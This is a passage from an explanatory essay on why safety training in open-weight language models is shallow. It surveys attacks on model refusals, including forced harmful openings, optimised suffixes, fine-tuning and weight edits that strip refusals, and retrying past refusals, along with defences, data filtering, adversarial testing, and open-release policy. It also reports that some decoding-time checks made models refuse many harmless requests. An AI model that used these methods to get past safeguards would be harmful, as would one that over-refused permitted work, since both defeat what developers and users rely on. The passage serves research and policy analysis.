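If training on complete refusals makes safety shallow, an obvious remedy is to train on answers that start badly and recover. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y | x′)]

The first term rewards the model for refusing after k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers y to harmless requests x′.

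After this training, the success rate of forcing 5 harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of forcing 40 fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's predictions now differed from the base model's well into a harmful answer. The success rate of optimised suffixes on AdvBench also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0%, although the training examples contained no such suffixes. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results are the best evidence that shallowness causes the weakness.

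The repair is only partial. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of training. After 500 forced tokens of a harmful answer, it refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused almost none. An attacker who can supply longer openings can still get past it. The researchers also found that brief fine-tuning on harmless instructions removed most of the protection.

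Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) got some of the same benefit without recovery examples in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. Their training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. They sorted the pairs by how readily the model favoured the safe answer before this training, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. The table compares this curriculum with the same kind of training on pairs in random order.

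| Model | Forced openings succeed after ordinary training | After curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

To check whether the effect went deeper, the researchers measured how much the training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer, given the unsafe tokens before it. This directly measures the second factor in the product. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The remaining success rates are considerable. These experiments started from versions of the models whose refusals had already been removed. The researchers also applied the curriculum to the original releases, which already gave very few harmful answers on the safety benchmarks, and it maintained or slightly improved their safety.

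Other defences now include recovery training too. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to refuse after varied openings that agree to the request, as part of a defence aimed mainly at people who edit refusals out of the weights. The defence ranked first of seven on an overall score across eight models, in tests that included forced openings.

All three repairs are in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them. Removing them requires changing the weights, which ProMan does not need to do.

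### Repairs that someone has to run

Any-Depth Alignment checks an answer while the model is writing it, without changing the model's weights. In chat models, a short marker opens the model's turn, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests just after that marker. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues insert the marker again in the middle of an answer. In one version, the program pauses at intervals, inserts the marker in a separate copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the answer. In the other version, the program uses a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the marker to determine whether to stop.

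The classifier version refused close to 100% of harmful requests even after 2,500 forced tokens, and it refused almost no harmless ones. The activations evidently contain the information needed to recognise a harmful answer long after the model has stopped using it to refuse.

Yang and colleagues retested both versions on the two 2026 models. With the checks, short forced openings succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the models also refused 38% to 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Without the checks, the models refused 6% and 12%. Their own method, J-Anchor, restores the refusal signal whenever it drops below a target set before the forced opening. On the three models in their main results, short openings succeeded at most 3.8% of the time with J-Anchor, and the models refused 6% to 16% of the XSTest requests.

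Neither method protects a model from the person running it. J-Anchor changes activations during each run, so a user can run the model without it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues say Any-Depth Alignment has the same limitation, and consider it most realistic where an operator controls the server.

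## What does the finding mean for releasing model weights?

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its decoding, and ProMan shows that this control is often enough to get past a refusal. A developer who releases weights therefore can't count on refusals alone to stop a determined user. Refusals still stop someone who asks once and gives up, and they help companies that build ordinary products on the model. Zhang and colleagues called for better safeguards but did not ask developers to stop releasing models.

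Forced openings may work because safety training is shallow, in which case deeper training, such as the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, may protect against them. But a person who controls the decoding of an open-weight model also has its weights and can change them.

### Fine-tuning removes refusals too

In October 2023, the month of the ProMan preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers (*Shadow Alignment*, 2023). This took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The models then answered kinds of harmful questions that were not in the training examples, in French and Chinese as well as English, and remained useful for ordinary requests. Later that month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had cut the refusal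 rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1%, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

The method still worked on a much newer model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its own gpt-oss before release. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and the model kept its general abilities.

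Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. They measure this tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights on a small batch of text. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other teams attack them. For a seven-billion-parameter model, 500 steps can take about an hour on two processors.

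A defence against fine-tuning can also leave a model open to easier attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked defended models without fine-tuning them. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. One of the attacks edits the weights to suppress refusals, and they propose a defence against it.

This matters more because nobody can recall released weights. A company that hosts a model can respond to a new attack by changing the model or its filters. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but can't reverse a release. A safeguard in released weights therefore has to withstand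 attacks invented after the release, as ProMan was for the models it defeated.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Zhang and colleagues suggested two countermeasures that target what a model has learned. A forced opening makes a model continue, but the continuation can draw only on what the model has learned or can infer. Developers could use a language model to screen harmful and private material out of the pre-training data. For models already in circulation, they could try model editing, which changes parameters to alter particular facts, or machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested neither countermeasure because of the computation required.

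O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tested the first idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Their strong filter removed any document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have removed from the final stage of training, and took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

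To measure the effect, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that tends to accompany knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

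They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This is good evidence that filtering keeps models from learning the material, while post-training defences mostly hide what they have learned. It fits the evidence cited by Casper and colleagues that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training.

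A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is persuasive when the person needs a single fact, but less so when a capable model can search by itself and combine what it finds.

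The test also measures factual knowledge in fairly small models, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering works better for some harms than for others. Many AdvBench prompts ask for things such as racist posts, which need no specialist knowledge. A biology filter would not prevent these, and even a broad filter might have little effect. Where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, a filter removes both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such cases are hard to get right, but still considers filtering the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak.

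Light filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving, and found no substantial difference in biology. Halving the number of documents a model sees on a subject evidently has a very different effect from removing almost all of them.

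The evidence on unlearning is much less encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pre-training. They got better results by suppressing knowledge during pre-training, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical text from the ordinary training data and alternated ordinary updates with ones that made the model less likely to produce medical text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make a one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one. This makes the knowledge harder to restore but not impossible, and one billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

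Data filtering, the first of the two countermeasures, has held up better than the second. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. It also found that filtering out viral proteins made specialised biological models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others. But filtering has to happen before training, as Zhang and colleagues recognised, so it can't protect models that have already been released.

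### Testing the model that an attacker could make

If users can remove refusals, a released model's refusal rate is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Wallace and colleagues make this criticism of earlier open releases. For gpt-oss, they asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, assuming the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

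They removed the refusals and then trained the larger gpt-oss model to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialist data and a web browser. The trained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

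OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below "High" in both areas. The researchers also found that, on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, which OpenAI went on to release.

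OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after hostile training is far better than counting refusals, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard that users can remove. But OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold and then judged its own product. Its researchers also had only the tools available in 2025, and people will later have better ones to use on the weights. On the other hand, OpenAI gave the rival open models no hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do.

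Government testers have since examined stronger open models, though not in this way. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a leading Chinese open model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI left the model's refusals in place even when measuring its capabilities, and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference for cyber tasks, since the model hardly refused them, but it could matter more in biology.

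Z.ai, the developer, was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The delay gave the partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still act on them. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, the journalists Baptista and Chen report, but the screening helps only where someone chooses to run it.

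Z.ai also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because access controls and monitoring can reduce some of the risk from a closed model after release, but not from an open one.

### The case for restriction and the case for openness

People who want to restrict open weights can make their case even if no current model is catastrophic, because capabilities are growing and the release of even one sufficiently dangerous model could not be undone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out part of this reasoning. Defenders have time to prepare while only closed models have a dangerous ability, but that time runs out when an open model catches up.

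This argument now has the most evidence in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison, though they also say that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

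Defenders of open release ask what a new model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the risk with the release minus the risk from what people can already do with search engines, existing open models and other tools, taking society's defences into account in both cases. A model that explains how to commit a crime adds little risk if a search engine explains it just as well. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and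 recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Decisions about releasing weights should also take the benefits into account. Outside researchers can study a model's internals only if they have the weights, and nearly everything known about ProMan and shallow safety training comes from such research. Companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a provider. Open models also give smaller firms a way to compete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an openly partisan report, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

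Open models can strengthen defence as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

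Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but assessing it one release at a time can hide how small increases add up. If ten successive models each raise some dangerous capability by 5% over the last, every developer can truthfully call its own increase small, yet the total increase is 63%. The comparison is also least informative for the first open model to reach a new level of danger, because no earlier open model can serve as a baseline. It is most convincing for later models at the same level, where refusing to release would achieve little.

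Another defence of openness is that the largest models need expertise and expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of such models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But that barrier doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched the performance of the best models within a year.

### How far behind are open models?

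The time available to defenders depends on the gap between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached the scores of leading open models on a general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the gap in cybersecurity for Epoch AI in October 2026. AISI had measured it a few months earlier with different tests.

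| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | general | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (US) | general | 177 days |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (China) | cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (China) | cyber | 4–7 months |

Raschka's figures are for December 3, 2026. They probably understate the lag behind the leading laboratories, which may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, but Barry's later figure gives no sign that it is still shrinking, and in either case defenders have only months to prepare.

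Open models can also be much cheaper to use. According to AISI, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than the others. Refusals hardly hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. Someone who wanted such a model's help with a cyberattack would seldom need to force the opening words of its reply or change its weights.

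### Law and policy

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. If the weights are open, developers have to do much of this risk reduction before release.

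The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but, according to The Next Web, leaves out open ones. That omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, because developers can still correct closed models after release but not open ones.
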